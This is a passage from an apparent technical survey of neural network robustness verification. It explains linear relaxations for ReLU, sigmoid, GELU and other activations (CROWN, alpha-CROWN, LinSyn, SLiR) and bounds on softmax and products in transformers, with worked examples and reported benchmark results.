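CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, allows the two lines to have different slopes. For ReLU, it sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. In a test on 100 images per network, CROWN's average certified radius was 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. For perturbations measured pixel by pixel, the average rose from 0.00823 to 0.00997 on a four-layer MNIST network and from 0.00134 to 0.00169 on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long, partly because lines with different slopes require separate coefficients for the upper and lower bounds.

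DeepPoly, which the group behind DeepZ published in 2019, comes from abstract interpretation. According to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), its abstract domain stores two numerical limits for each neuron, plus two affine expressions that bound the neuron from below and above in terms of other neurons. For an unstable ReLU, *QEBVerif* (2022) gives DeepPoly the same rule as CROWN, with a lower slope of 0 or 1, whichever produces the smaller area. Baader and colleagues describe DeepPoly and CROWN as mathematically identical.

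DeepPoly's backward substitution can also produce a candidate bound at each layer by inserting the numerical limits of that layer's neurons. Every candidate is sound, so the verifier can keep the tightest one. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) identifies backward substitution as the most computationally demanding part of the analysis.

### Why the smallest area can give a worse bound

The running example shows that area is an unreliable guide to the final bound. Since l = −1 and u = 1 for a, every lower slope gives an area of 1, but the lower bound on the absolute difference varies from −1 to 0 depending on the slope. The area weights all values of z equally and is calculated without the rest of the network, while the output bound depends on how later layers combine the neuron with other quantities. Here the later layer subtracts a from 2c, and the inputs cancel only when the slope is 0.5.

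In the deeper example, the least-area rule causes a second problem. It chooses slope 1 for c, which gives the pre-activation bounds [−1.5, 0.5] for d, although the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Because 0.5 is smaller than 1.5, the rule then chooses slope 0 for e. The final calculation becomes

e − c ≥ −c ≥ −(a + 1)/2 ≥ −1.

This is no better than the interval bound. Slope 1 for e would also have been sound and would have given −0.5, but the rule gave a different slope because the lower limit on d was loose. Fast-Lin finds the exact range of d and uses slope 0.5 at both neurons, which gives −0.75.

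| Method | Lower slope α | Lower bound on the absolute difference | Lower bound on e − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin; Wong and Kolter | u/(u − l) | 0 | −0.75 |
| CROWN; DeepPoly | 0 or 1, by smallest area | −1 | −1 |
| Best possible slopes | Chosen for each bound | 0 | −0.5 |
| True minimum | | 0 | −0.5 |

Fast-Lin does better than CROWN on both outputs here, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The least-area rule can therefore work well on average across large networks and still be a poor choice for a particular neuron. Kern and colleagues likewise call least-area lines locally optimal but warn that these lines may not give the tightest output bound.

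The best slope also depends on what the verifier is bounding. For neuron c, slope 0 gives the best lower bound on c, slope 0.5 on d, and slope 1 on e − c. Each bound is sound on its own, so the verifier can use a different slope for each.

### Optimising the slopes with α-CROWN

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them to improve the output bound, a method now usually called α-CROWN. It can use the same gradient methods that train neural networks, because backward substitution consists mainly of matrix products and choices based on sign. The calculation also runs efficiently on graphics processors, to which standard linear programming solvers are poorly suited.

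Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, set out a version of the algorithm for their work on networks that decode images sent by radio. It first computes interval bounds for every layer and gives each unstable neuron an initial slope. Each round then has three steps:

1. Working forwards through the layers, compute new bounds for each layer by backward substitution with the current slopes.
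2. Calculate how the final lower bound would change with a small change in each slope.
3. Move each slope a short distance in the direction that raises the bound, and return any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearer end.

For the absolute difference, the bound −|2α − 1| rises at a rate of 2 as α increases towards 0.5 and falls at the same rate beyond it. A search that starts from CROWN's slope of 1 therefore moves down towards 0.5, and the bound rises from −1 towards 0. The verifier can stop after any round of optimisation because every slope in [0, 1] is sound. Each extra round requires another full set of backward substitutions, so the gain in tightness has to justify the time. Le and colleagues treat DeepPoly as the special case with no rounds.

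For fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give the same output bound as the linear program with full triangles. This follows from Wong and Kolter's dual, in which the slopes are the only free variables. In the absolute difference, for example, a slope of 0.5 weights c ≥ 0 and c ≥ a equally, and this single line gives the same bound as the two lower sides together.

Xu and colleagues point out that optimising the slopes can improve on such a linear program, because the program takes the pre-activation bounds as fixed, while α-CROWN can tighten them. In the deeper example, changing the slope for c from 1 to 0.5 narrows the range of d from [−1.5, 0.5] to [−0.5, 0.5]. This reduces the largest gap in the triangle for e from 0.375 to 0.25. Linear programming could achieve the same improvement by solving two programs for every neuron. Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this kind on small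 networks and found it orders of magnitude slower than CROWN.

Gradient search may not find the best slopes. Slopes from different layers multiply one another, so the search can reach a point where changing any one slope alone does not improve the bound. This happens in the deeper example when both slopes are 0.5 and the bound on e − c is −0.75. Changing the slope for c alone has no effect, and changing the slope for e alone makes the bound worse. Changing both to 1, however, raises the bound to −0.5. The starting point and the details of the search can therefore affect the bound, but they cannot make it unsound.

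### The maximum stays at 1.5

For the maximum of x1 and x2, optimising α does not help. The output is x2 + c, so an upper bound uses the upper line for c:

x2 + c ≤ x2 + (a + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The lower slope does not appear in this calculation, so changing it would not tighten the bound. Changing the upper line would not help either, because any line above the ReLU must be at least 0 at a = −1 and at least 1 at a = 1, and therefore at least 0.5 at a = 0. The bound is then at least 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 at the input (1, 1), where a is 0. The full triangle also includes c = 0.5 at that input, so the linear program returns 1.5 as well.

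Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that α-CROWN's lines lose no precision if the inputs to a layer's activations can take every combination of values within their separate limits. As with intervals, this kind of error arises because many of those combinations are impossible. The error can be severe when the perturbation region is a Euclidean ball, since the corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

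An exact bound on the maximum requires the inequality c ≤ 1 − x2, which relates c to x2 rather than to its input a. No relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can include this inequality, and Salman and colleagues prove that such relaxations share a limit on their tightness.

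## Linear bounds for sigmoid, tanh and other smooth activations

Backward substitution works for any activation function that has one sound line below it and one above it between the pre-activation bounds. CROWN, as Zhang and colleagues presented it, already handled sigmoid, tanh and arctan as well as ReLU. But these smooth functions are not linear on any interval, so no neuron is ever stable, and the verifier must use the curvature to determine which lines are valid.

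### Chords and tangents

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. It is convex (bending upwards) for negative z and concave (bending downwards) for positive z, with an inflection point at z = 0. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, tanh is the same curve rescaled and shifted, and the rules for sigmoid also apply to it.

A chord joins the two ends of the graph over an interval. A tangent touches the graph at a point d and has the graph's slope there, which for the sigmoid is σ′(d) = σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). Where the graph is concave, the chord lies on or below it and every tangent lies on or above it. Where the graph is convex, these positions reverse.

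The interval [0, 2] is concave, with σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(2) = 0.881. The chord and the tangent at z = 1 give

0.500 + 0.190z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.534 + 0.197z.

At z = 1 the chord is at 0.690 and the tangent is at 0.731, about 0.041 apart. The gap is 0.034 at z = 0 and 0.047 at z = 2. An interval relaxation would allow any output between 0.5 and 0.881 for every z, a range of 0.381.

Tighter pre-activation bounds also help smooth functions more than ReLUs. The chord of a sigmoid over an interval of width w is at most about 0.012w² from the curve, so halving the width tends to cut the error to about a quarter. On [1, 2], for instance, the chord and the midpoint tangent are 0.012 apart at the midpoint. Halving both bounds of an unstable ReLU only halves the largest gap in its relaxation.

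### Intervals that cross the inflection point

On [−2, 2], the chord is above the sigmoid for negative z and below it for positive z, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Some tangents also fail as upper bounds. The tangent at z = 0.5 has height 0.035 at z = −2, below the sigmoid's value of 0.119. The tangent at z = 1 has height 0.141 there and is a valid upper bound.

The boundary between valid and invalid tangents is the one that passes exactly through the left end of the graph. Its touching point d satisfies

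σ(d) − σ′(d)(d + 2) = σ(−2).

Here d appears both inside and outside an exponential, so it has no simple formula. Numerically, d is about 0.917, and the line is 0.527 + 0.204z. By symmetry, 0.473 + 0.204z is a valid lower line that passes through the right end and touches the sigmoid at −0.917.

CROWN finds such touching points by binary search. The search keeps one point that gives a sound line and one that doesn't, and repeatedly tests the midpoint to narrow the gap. If it stops early and uses the point that gives a sound line, the bound is slightly loose but still sound.

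The chord can still be a valid bound on some intervals that cross zero. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares the chord's slope with the sigmoid's slope at each end. If the sigmoid is steeper than the chord at the left end and flatter at the right end, the chord is a valid lower bound. This happens on [−1, 3.5], where the chord has slope 0.156 and the sigmoid has slopes 0.197 and 0.028 at the ends. If the chord is steeper than the sigmoid at both ends, as on [−2, 2], the verifier needs a tangent line for both the upper and lower bounds.

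### Competing meanings of "tightest"

Even on a concave stretch, there are infinitely many valid tangents. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) calls a line tightest if no other valid line is tighter, and notes that many lines can qualify. For an unstable ReLU, every lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 qualifies. Every tangent on a concave stretch also qualifies, because no valid line can be tighter at the point where the tangent touches the curve. A verifier therefore needs another rule to choose among them.

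The most common rule is to minimize the area between the line and the curve. The area under a line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the upper line that minimizes the area also has the smallest gap at the midpoint. On a concave stretch, this line is the tangent at the midpoint, which is z = 1 for [0, 2]. The verifier VeriNet follows this rule. Another verifier, DeepCert, uses the tangent parallel to the chord, which touches the curve at z = 1.07 on the same interval.

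Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose a different rule in their tool NeWise. The upper line must be exact at the right end of the interval and the lower line exact at the left end, so the lines never overstate the neuron's own output range. Area is used only to choose among lines that meet this condition. On [−2, 2], the upper line is the tangent at the right end, 0.671 + 0.105z, and the lower line is the tangent at the left end, 0.329 + 0.105z. These are 0.342 apart, while the least-area lines are 0.055 apart.

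All of these rules look at one neuron at a time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues call a choice of lines network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any output. Their illustration is a small network whose final output works out to

f = 7σ(x1 − x2) − σ(x1 + x2),

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Each sigmoid then has an input between −2 and 2, and the aim is to prove that f is positive. For all the lines considered here, the lower bound on f is lowest at x1 = −1, x2 = 1, where the first sigmoid's input is −2 and the second's is 0. The bound therefore depends on just two heights, that of the first neuron's lower line at −2 and that of the second neuron's upper line at 0.

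| Lines | Lower line at −2 | Upper line at 0 | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least area for both neurons | 0.065 | 0.527 | −0.075 |
| End tangents for both neurons | 0.119 | 0.671 | 0.164 |
| End tangent for the first, least area for the second | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.307 |
| The sigmoid itself | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.334 |

With rounded coefficients, the paper gives −0.079, 0.177 and 0.307 for the three choices of lines. The end tangents enclose six times the area of the least-area lines, yet they prove a true property that the least-area lines fail to prove. The best result uses a different rule for each neuron, so applying one rule to every neuron would not have found it.

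The same unpredictability appears on trained networks. Across 20 sigmoid networks tested with 100 images each, VeriNet certified the larger average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other 7. The differences were mostly 1% or less, so the two rules are nearly interchangeable in practice.

### Where the best lines are known

For a network with one hidden layer, the pre-activation bounds are exact and do not depend on the choice of lines. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues, finding the lines that are tightest for the network as a whole is then a convex problem, which they solve by gradient descent on the touching points. With more layers, the lines chosen for earlier layers change the intervals of later neurons, and the problem is no longer convex.

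For deeper networks, the NeWise lines are provably network-wise tightest if every weight after the first layer is non-negative and, in the first layer, each input's weights to all neurons have the same sign. Under these conditions, raising any one input moves every neuron in the same direction. One corner of the input box therefore puts all neurons at their lower limits at once, and every lower line is exact at that corner.

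The theorem identifies the best lines for this narrow class of networks, but interval arithmetic already gives exact output ranges for them. If all neurons reach their lower limits at the same input, combining those limits layer by layer gives the true minimum of each output. The same holds for upper limits and the true maximum. Zhang, Wu and colleagues mention malware and spam detection as uses for non-negative networks, but their image classifiers of this type reached accuracies of only about 90% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10.

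On 22 non-negative sigmoid networks, NeWise certified a larger average radius than all three tools it was compared with, by 2% to 96%. The paper's headline improvement of 251% is in the standard deviation of the certified radii across images on a tanh network, not in their average. The comparison did not include interval bounds.

Among ordinary networks, whose weights have both signs, NeWise beat DeepCert and VeriNet on all 11 convolutional networks, usually by 1% to 6% but by 35% on the deepest. It did worse than both on all nine fully connected networks, by 5% to 12%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be closer to monotone because they reuse the same weights across the image. They know of no way to find the best rule for a fully connected network except to try each one.

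### Tuning the tangent points

If no fixed rule is reliably best, a program can search for good tangent points for each problem. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with SMAC, a general tool for tuning algorithm settings. The method reduces the choice to two numbers shared by the whole network, a starting point s and a multiplier ψ. Each neuron's tangent point starts at s, and the verifier multiplies it by ψ until the line is valid. Neurons have different intervals, so their final tangent points differ.

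For each image, SMAC tries 150 pairs of values for s and ψ. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that predicts the lower bound on the network's output for a given pair, then uses the model to pick the next pair. The check on each line keeps the bounds sound, so a poor pair can only make them loose. The method covers S-shaped functions, and the experiments used sigmoid and tanh.

The tests compared tuned tangent points with CROWN's binary search on four networks, each at four perturbation radii, using the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For sigmoid networks, the baseline also used α-optimisation. The mean lower bound improved by 25% on average, and in the most extreme case it rose from −15.6 to −5.5.

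These gains rarely led to new proofs. Over all 16 settings, the number of proofs rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600 attempts, and the largest gain was from 5 to 8, on a fully connected network at the smallest radius. Raising a bound from −15.6 to −5.5 does not produce a proof because the bound is still negative, and where the bounds were already close to zero, tuning changed them very little. Tuning only two shared numbers also leaves little room to treat neurons differently, and the example above suggests that much of the benefit comes from doing so.

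### Synthesising lines for any function

Newer activation functions do not divide into a convex half and a concave half. Swish, also called SiLU and defined as z·σ(z), is convex between about −2.4 and 2.4 and concave outside that range. GELU, defined as zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, has a similar shape. Kern and colleagues note that GPT, BERT and vision transformers use GELU, and that LLaMA uses a variant of Swish.

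A verifier can break such a function into simpler operations and bound each in turn, as the tool auto_LiRPA does. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, show how much this can lose for Swish on [−1.5, 5.5]. The tool first bounds s = σ(z) by lines, including s ≤ 0.22z + 0.51. It then has to bound the product zs. Since z is at least −1.5 and s at least 0.18, (z + 1.5)(s − 0.18) is never negative, which rearranges to

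zs ≥ 0.18z − 1.5s + 0.27.

Substituting the upper line for s gives zs ≥ −0.15z − 0.495. At z = 2 this bound is −0.80, while Swish is 1.76. The bound on the product allows s to be large when z is at its lowest, although s is a function of z and is smallest there. A single line fitted directly to Swish can reach 1.756 at z = 2.

LinSyn fits lines to the whole function, using only its definition. To find an upper line, it takes three steps:

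1. Sample the function at evenly spaced points and solve a small linear program for the line with the least area that lies on or above all the samples.
2. Use a local optimiser to estimate how far the function rises above this line between the samples, and shift the line up by that amount plus a margin of slightly more than 10^−6.
3. Ask the solver dReal to prove that the function never exceeds the line. If the proof fails, raise the line by 10^−6 and try again.

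Only the third step guarantees soundness. dReal divides the interval into pieces and uses interval arithmetic to bound the difference between the line and the function on each piece. It stops when it has ruled out a violation everywhere or reached a very small piece on which it cannot decide whether a violation exists. It accepts a very wide range of functions, including those with several inputs.

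Paulsen and Wang demonstrate the method on a sigmoid over [−1, 3.5], sampled at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The best upper line for these samples is 0.511 + 0.204z, which passes through the points at 0.25 and 1.5. (The printed coefficients, 0.649 and 0.104, give a line below the sigmoid at 1.5.) Between those two points the sigmoid rises up to 0.016 above the line, so the line is shifted up by that amount, to 0.527 + 0.204z. At the midpoint of the interval, the shifted line is only 0.005 higher than the best possible line, and more samples would reduce the difference.

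LinSyn was tested inside auto_LiRPA on 100 random test inputs for each network, excluding those the network misclassified. The perturbation radius was 8/255 for MNIST, 1/255 for CIFAR-10, and 0.04 on the first word for networks that judge whether film reviews are positive.

| Network | Proved by decomposition | Proved with LinSyn | Time by decomposition | Time with LinSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% | 15 s | 796 s |
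| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 s | 814 s |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% | 69 s | 1,077 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 s | 1,163 s |
| Film reviews, LSTM with sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 s | 1,074 s |

The last row is an LSTM, a recurrent network that multiplies activations of two different inputs, such as σ(x)·tanh(y). Decomposition loses little there because the two factors can vary separately. LinSyn's gains come from functions whose factors share an input, but it can be slow. On the MNIST network with Swish, it took 53 times as long as decomposition.

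### Shifting a line of any slope

LinSyn produces one fixed line on each side of a function. Optimising the slopes, as α-CROWN does for ReLU, requires a new sound line after every change of slope, and calling a solver each time would take far too long. In June 2026, Kern and colleagues described a way round this, called SLiR. It treats the slope m as free and calculates how high the line must be:

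b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of [ f(z) − mz ].

The line mz + b(m) is then a sound upper line for every m. Replacing the maximum by a minimum gives a lower line.

The maximum of f(z) − mz can occur only at l, at u, or where the slope of f equals m, and for some functions these points can be found exactly. For the sigmoid, σ′(z) = m means σ(1 − σ) = m, so σ(z) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m). With m = 0.2 on [−2, 2], the solutions are σ = 0.724 at z = 0.962 and σ = 0.276 at z = −0.962. The verifier evaluates σ(z) − 0.2z at z = 0.962, −0.962, −2 and 2, which gives 0.531, 0.469, 0.519 and 0.481. The largest and smallest values give the upper line 0.2z + 0.531 and the lower line 0.2z + 0.469, with no search for a tangent point. Tanh and ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, have similar formulas.

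GELU, Swish and several others have no such formula. For these, SLiR approximates the function with a chain of short straight segments, then shifts each one far enough to guarantee that it lies above (or below) the function. It calculates the shift from sampled values and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change and therefore how much it can change between samples. More samples tighten this limit. SLiR builds the segments once, before optimisation starts. To find b(m) for a new slope, it then only has to check the ends of the segments, and the line is sound because the segments bound the function.

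Any slope can give a sound bound, but many give bounds that are looser than necessary. If an upper line for the sigmoid on [−2, 2] has a slope outside the range from 0.105 to 0.204, some line with a slope in that range is tighter over the whole interval, except possibly at one end. SLiR keeps each slope within the corresponding range for its neuron. When Kern and colleagues allowed wider ranges, the number of proofs fell from 86 to 79 on one set of MNIST problems and from 32 to 25 on another.

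Their main test used convolutional networks with six activation functions, 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the same radii as LinSyn's image tests. They first attacked each image to look for a violation, which sets an upper limit on how many images any verifier could prove robust. The table gives the MNIST results for five of the functions. Mish and LiSHT multiply z by a tanh expression, and LogLog is an S-shaped curve.

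| Activation | No violation found | LinSyn | α-CROWN | SLiR, initial slopes | SLiR, optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 72 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 76 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | not supported | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | not supported | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| LogLog | 85 | 23 | failed | 23 | 32 |

The paper's headline claim of up to 7.8 times as many proofs comes from LiSHT, for which an earlier method by Paulsen and Wang that prepares its lines in advance proved 11 properties. For GELU, the most widely used function in the table, SLiR with optimised slopes proved only three more properties than LinSyn and took 5,794 seconds, compared with 1,345 for LinSyn and 647 for SLiR with its initial slopes. Most of the improvement over α-CROWN on Swish, Mish and LiSHT came from bounding each function as a whole, since it was already present before the slopes were optimised.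 Slope optimisation made a larger difference for LogLog.

For sigmoid and tanh, which α-CROWN handles with hand-made rules, SLiR had almost no advantage. On fully connected networks with six layers of 500 neurons, each method proved 33 properties for sigmoid, and for tanh, SLiR proved 21 and α-CROWN proved 20. SLiR was also slower, but it replaced 1,340 lines of activation-specific code with 154.

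On CIFAR-10, every method verified far fewer images than the number for which the attack found no violation. With GELU, SLiR verified 21 of 60 such images and LinSyn verified 20. With LiSHT, SLiR verified none of 56, with or without optimised slopes.

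## Softmax and products in transformers

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, for example one for each word of a text or each patch of an image. The bounds described so far can handle its feed-forward layers. Its attention layers are harder because they multiply uncertain quantities together and apply softmax, in which every output depends on all the inputs.

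An attention head computes three vectors from each token by affine maps: a query, a key and a value. For a given query q, it then takes three steps:

1. Score every key with a dot product, s_j = q·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the vectors.
2. Turn the K scores into weights a_j = e^(s_j)/(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)), which are positive and sum to 1. This function is the softmax.
3. Output the weighted sum of the values, a_1v_1 + … + a_Kv_K.

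When the input varies, the queries, keys, attention weights and values can vary too. Attention therefore multiplies two uncertain quantities both when it multiplies queries by keys and when it multiplies weights by values. In the softmax, raising one score lowers the weight of every other key.

### Four planes for a product

Suppose x lies in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy]. None of x − lx, ux − x, y − ly and uy − y can be negative, so neither can their products:

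(x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly,

(ux − x)(uy − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy,

(x − lx)(uy − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy,

(ux − x)(y − ly) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly.

These are the McCormick planes. Together they enclose the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the product over the box.

For x and y in [−1, 1], the lower planes for the product xy are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1, and the upper planes are x − y + 1 and −x + y + 1. At the origin the product is 0, but the planes allow any value from −1 to 1. No convex relaxation can be tighter at this point, because the origin is the midpoint of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the product is 1, and also of the other two corners, where it is −1. In general, the upper and lower bounds at the centre of the box are each off by the product of the two half-widths, so halving both ranges cuts the error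 to a quarter.

Linear bound propagation can keep only one lower plane and one upper plane, which may be much looser than keeping two of each. At (1, 1), the lower plane −x − y − 1 equals −3, while the product is 1. With both lower planes, the error is at most 1.

### The first transformer verifiers

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first verifier for transformers. It always uses the first and third planes above. These have simple formulas, so bounding a product takes constant time, whereas an earlier method for recurrent networks had to search for planes by gradient descent.

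Shi and colleagues' verifier breaks the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential and the reciprocal are both convex, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent from below. Attention makes each position depend on every other position, which slows backward substitution, so the verifier propagates bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest. For a sequence of n tokens, this reduces the work of the backward pass by a factor of order n. The resulting bounds are comparably tight to those from backward substitution alone, and much tighter than interval bounds.

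DeepT, which Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues published in 2021, uses zonotopes in which some noise terms share a joint limit on their norm. It rewrites the first softmax weight as

a_1 = 1/(1 + e^(s_2 − s_1) + … + e^(s_K − s_1)),

which avoids one multiplication, and it also enforces the rule that the weights sum to 1. Parameterised abstract interpretation, which Huang, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2026, belongs to the same family of methods, which bound the products and the softmax separately.

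A verifier that uses a convex solver can work with curved bounds, as long as the lower bound is convex and the upper bound is concave. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derive such bounds in two ways in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. The first still splits softmax into exponentials and a reciprocal, but uses each convex function as its own lower bound, so only the upper bounds need chords. The second uses the logarithm of the weight, −log(1 + e^(s_2 − s_1) + …), which is concave and can therefore serve as its own upper bound before the verifier applies the exponential.

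With two scores, the first weight is a sigmoid of s_1 − s_2. The table gives the bounds for a difference in [−2, 2], evaluated where the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds on exponentials and reciprocal | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Convex bounds on exponentials and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Convex bounds through the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |
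| Least-area lines fitted directly to the sigmoid | 0.473 | 0.527 |

Wei and colleagues prove that the upper bounds improve in this order for any number of scores. For the lower bounds, they prove the advantage of the logarithm only for two scores, though it usually held for more in their tests. The last row shows how much tightness the decomposition still loses. With more than two scores, the softmax is no longer a function of one variable, so a verifier cannot simply fit two lines to a curve.

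### Choosing a plane with a ReLU

The best plane for bounding a product depends on how later layers use the product. For x and y in [−1, 1], the expression xy + x + y equals (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1, so it is at least −1. Replacing xy with the lower plane −x − y − 1 gives this bound, while the lower plane x + y − 1 gives only −5. For xy − x − y, the first plane gives −5 and the second gives −1. A fixed choice such as that of Shi and colleagues therefore gives the looser bound for one of these expressions.

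Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, turn this choice into one that existing verifiers already know how to make. Let L1 and L2 be the two lower planes. The better of the two at each point is

max(L1, L2) = L1 + ReLU(L2 − L1).

The network itself contains no such ReLU, but the verifier can relax it like any other. Replacing it with the lower line α(L2 − L1), for α between 0 and 1, gives

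xy ≥ (1 − α)L1 + αL2.

Every such blend is sound, and a similar formula combines the upper planes. Shi and colleagues choose α = 0. Blending changes the coefficients of x and y so that more of the expression can cancel later, but it does not tighten the relaxation at the centre of the box, where the two planes meet.

Liu and colleagues test two ways of setting α. The rule-based version applies DeepPoly's least-area rule to the added ReLU. The ReLU's input, L2 − L1, has the range ±(ux − lx)(uy − ly) if the verifier has only separate limits on x and y. This range is symmetric, so both slopes give the same area, and the rule can select one plane over the other only when the verifier has a tighter range. The optimised version adjusts every α by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does, and stops when the margin becomes positive.

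The tests used text classifiers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 transformer layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a hidden size of 512, plus TinyBERT, a compact model with 4 layers. Each classified film or business reviews as positive or negative. The perturbation changed the vector for one word, and the verifier searched for the largest radius it could prove safe, measured by the sum of absolute changes. Each of the 10 models had 140 such tasks.

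On one-layer models, the new methods did about as well as Shi and colleagues' verifier. On six-layer models, the verified radius was up to 1.8 times as large with the rule and up to 3.6 times as large with optimisation. On TinyBERT, it was up to about 2.7 times as large. These are the best cases. The rule sometimes gave smaller radii than the original method, while the optimised version did so only once.

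For six-layer models trained on film reviews, a search took 11 seconds on average with Shi and colleagues' planes, 13 seconds with the rule and 974 seconds with optimisation. On TinyBERT, the times were 4, 5 and 281 seconds. Each optimisation step takes about as long as one run of the original method, so the extra time comes from the number of steps.

### Exact bounds from score intervals

The softmax bounds described above are general-purpose, because the verifier constructs them before it considers how the later layers use the weights. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, instead minimise the quantity that the verifier actually needs,

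c_1a_1 + … + c_Ka_K,

where each score s_j lies in its own interval and the coefficient c_j is a lower bound on what the value of key j contributes to the margin.

To see why the minimum lies at a corner of the box of scores, write y_j = e^(s_j). The objective becomes a weighted average of the coefficients,

R = (c_1y_1 + … + c_Ky_K)/(y_1 + … + y_K).

Fix every y except y_i, and let A and D be the sums of the other terms in the numerator and denominator. Then R = (c_iy_i + A)/(y_i + D), and its derivative is

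(c_iD − A)/(y_i + D)².

The sign of this derivative does not depend on y_i, so moving y_i to one end of its interval never increases R. Starting from any minimum, we can do this for each coordinate in turn and reach a corner with the same value.

The verifier needs to check only K + 1 of the box's 2^K corners. Raising a score pulls the average towards that key's coefficient, so at the minimum, keys with coefficients below the average have their highest scores and keys with coefficients above it have their lowest. (Keys exactly at the average make no difference.) Once the coefficients are sorted, each candidate corner corresponds to a point where the scores switch from high to low, and there are K + 1 such points. Running totals make each candidate quick to evaluate, so the calculation takes time of order K log K.

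For example, let three keys have coefficients 0, 1 and 2 and scores in [−1, 1]. The four candidates are 1, 0.320, 0.595 and 1, so the minimum is 0.320. Bounding each weight separately gives a lower bound of 0.190, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 raises it to 0.276.

The lower bound is the tightest possible for a verifier that uses only the coefficients and the separate score intervals, because some scores within those intervals attain it. But the network may be unable to produce those scores together, and a verifier that accounts for this can prove a tighter bound.

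Rezazadeh and Davoodi combine the calculation with CROWN, which supplies the score intervals, and call the result Vertex-CROWN. They tested it on small image classifiers that treat patches as tokens. The first three rows of the table show the share of correctly classified images that each method verified. The last two rows show the share of all images verified, for networks that also have a feed-forward part after the attention layer. For these networks, the new method takes the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each rival class.

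| Task | Radius per pixel | Accuracy | CROWN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 99.2% | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 99.3% | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 87.5% | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), full block | 0.02 | 70.8% | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, full block | 0.01 | 34.6% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

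The large gains come from the easiest task, telling 0 from 1. On the full blocks, other sources of error matter more, including loose bounds on the values and the relaxation of the feed-forward part. The sorting step takes only 0.0002 seconds per image, but constructing the other bounds raises the total for a full MNIST block from 0.11 seconds with CROWN to 1.13 seconds.

On small synthetic attention blocks, Vertex-CROWN was often competitive with much slower methods. In one setting with 4 tokens, it verified 62.5% of 24 trials, taking 0.03 seconds per trial. α-CROWN and a search that splits the problem into cases each verified 50%, but α-CROWN took 1.5 seconds and the search took 268. On a block with several heads and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, α-CROWN verified 41.0% at radius 0.03, while Vertex-CROWN verified 33.7%.

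### Keeping scores and values together

Separate intervals for scores and values do not capture that both depend on the same token. Suppose one key has score u and value 1 − u, with u in [−0.5, 0.5], and a second key has score 0 and value 0. The head's output is σ(u)(1 − u), whose maximum is 0.566, at u = −0.5. But the intervals allow the first key's highest score (0.5) to occur with its highest value (1.5), so even Vertex-Softmax gives an upper bound of 0.934.

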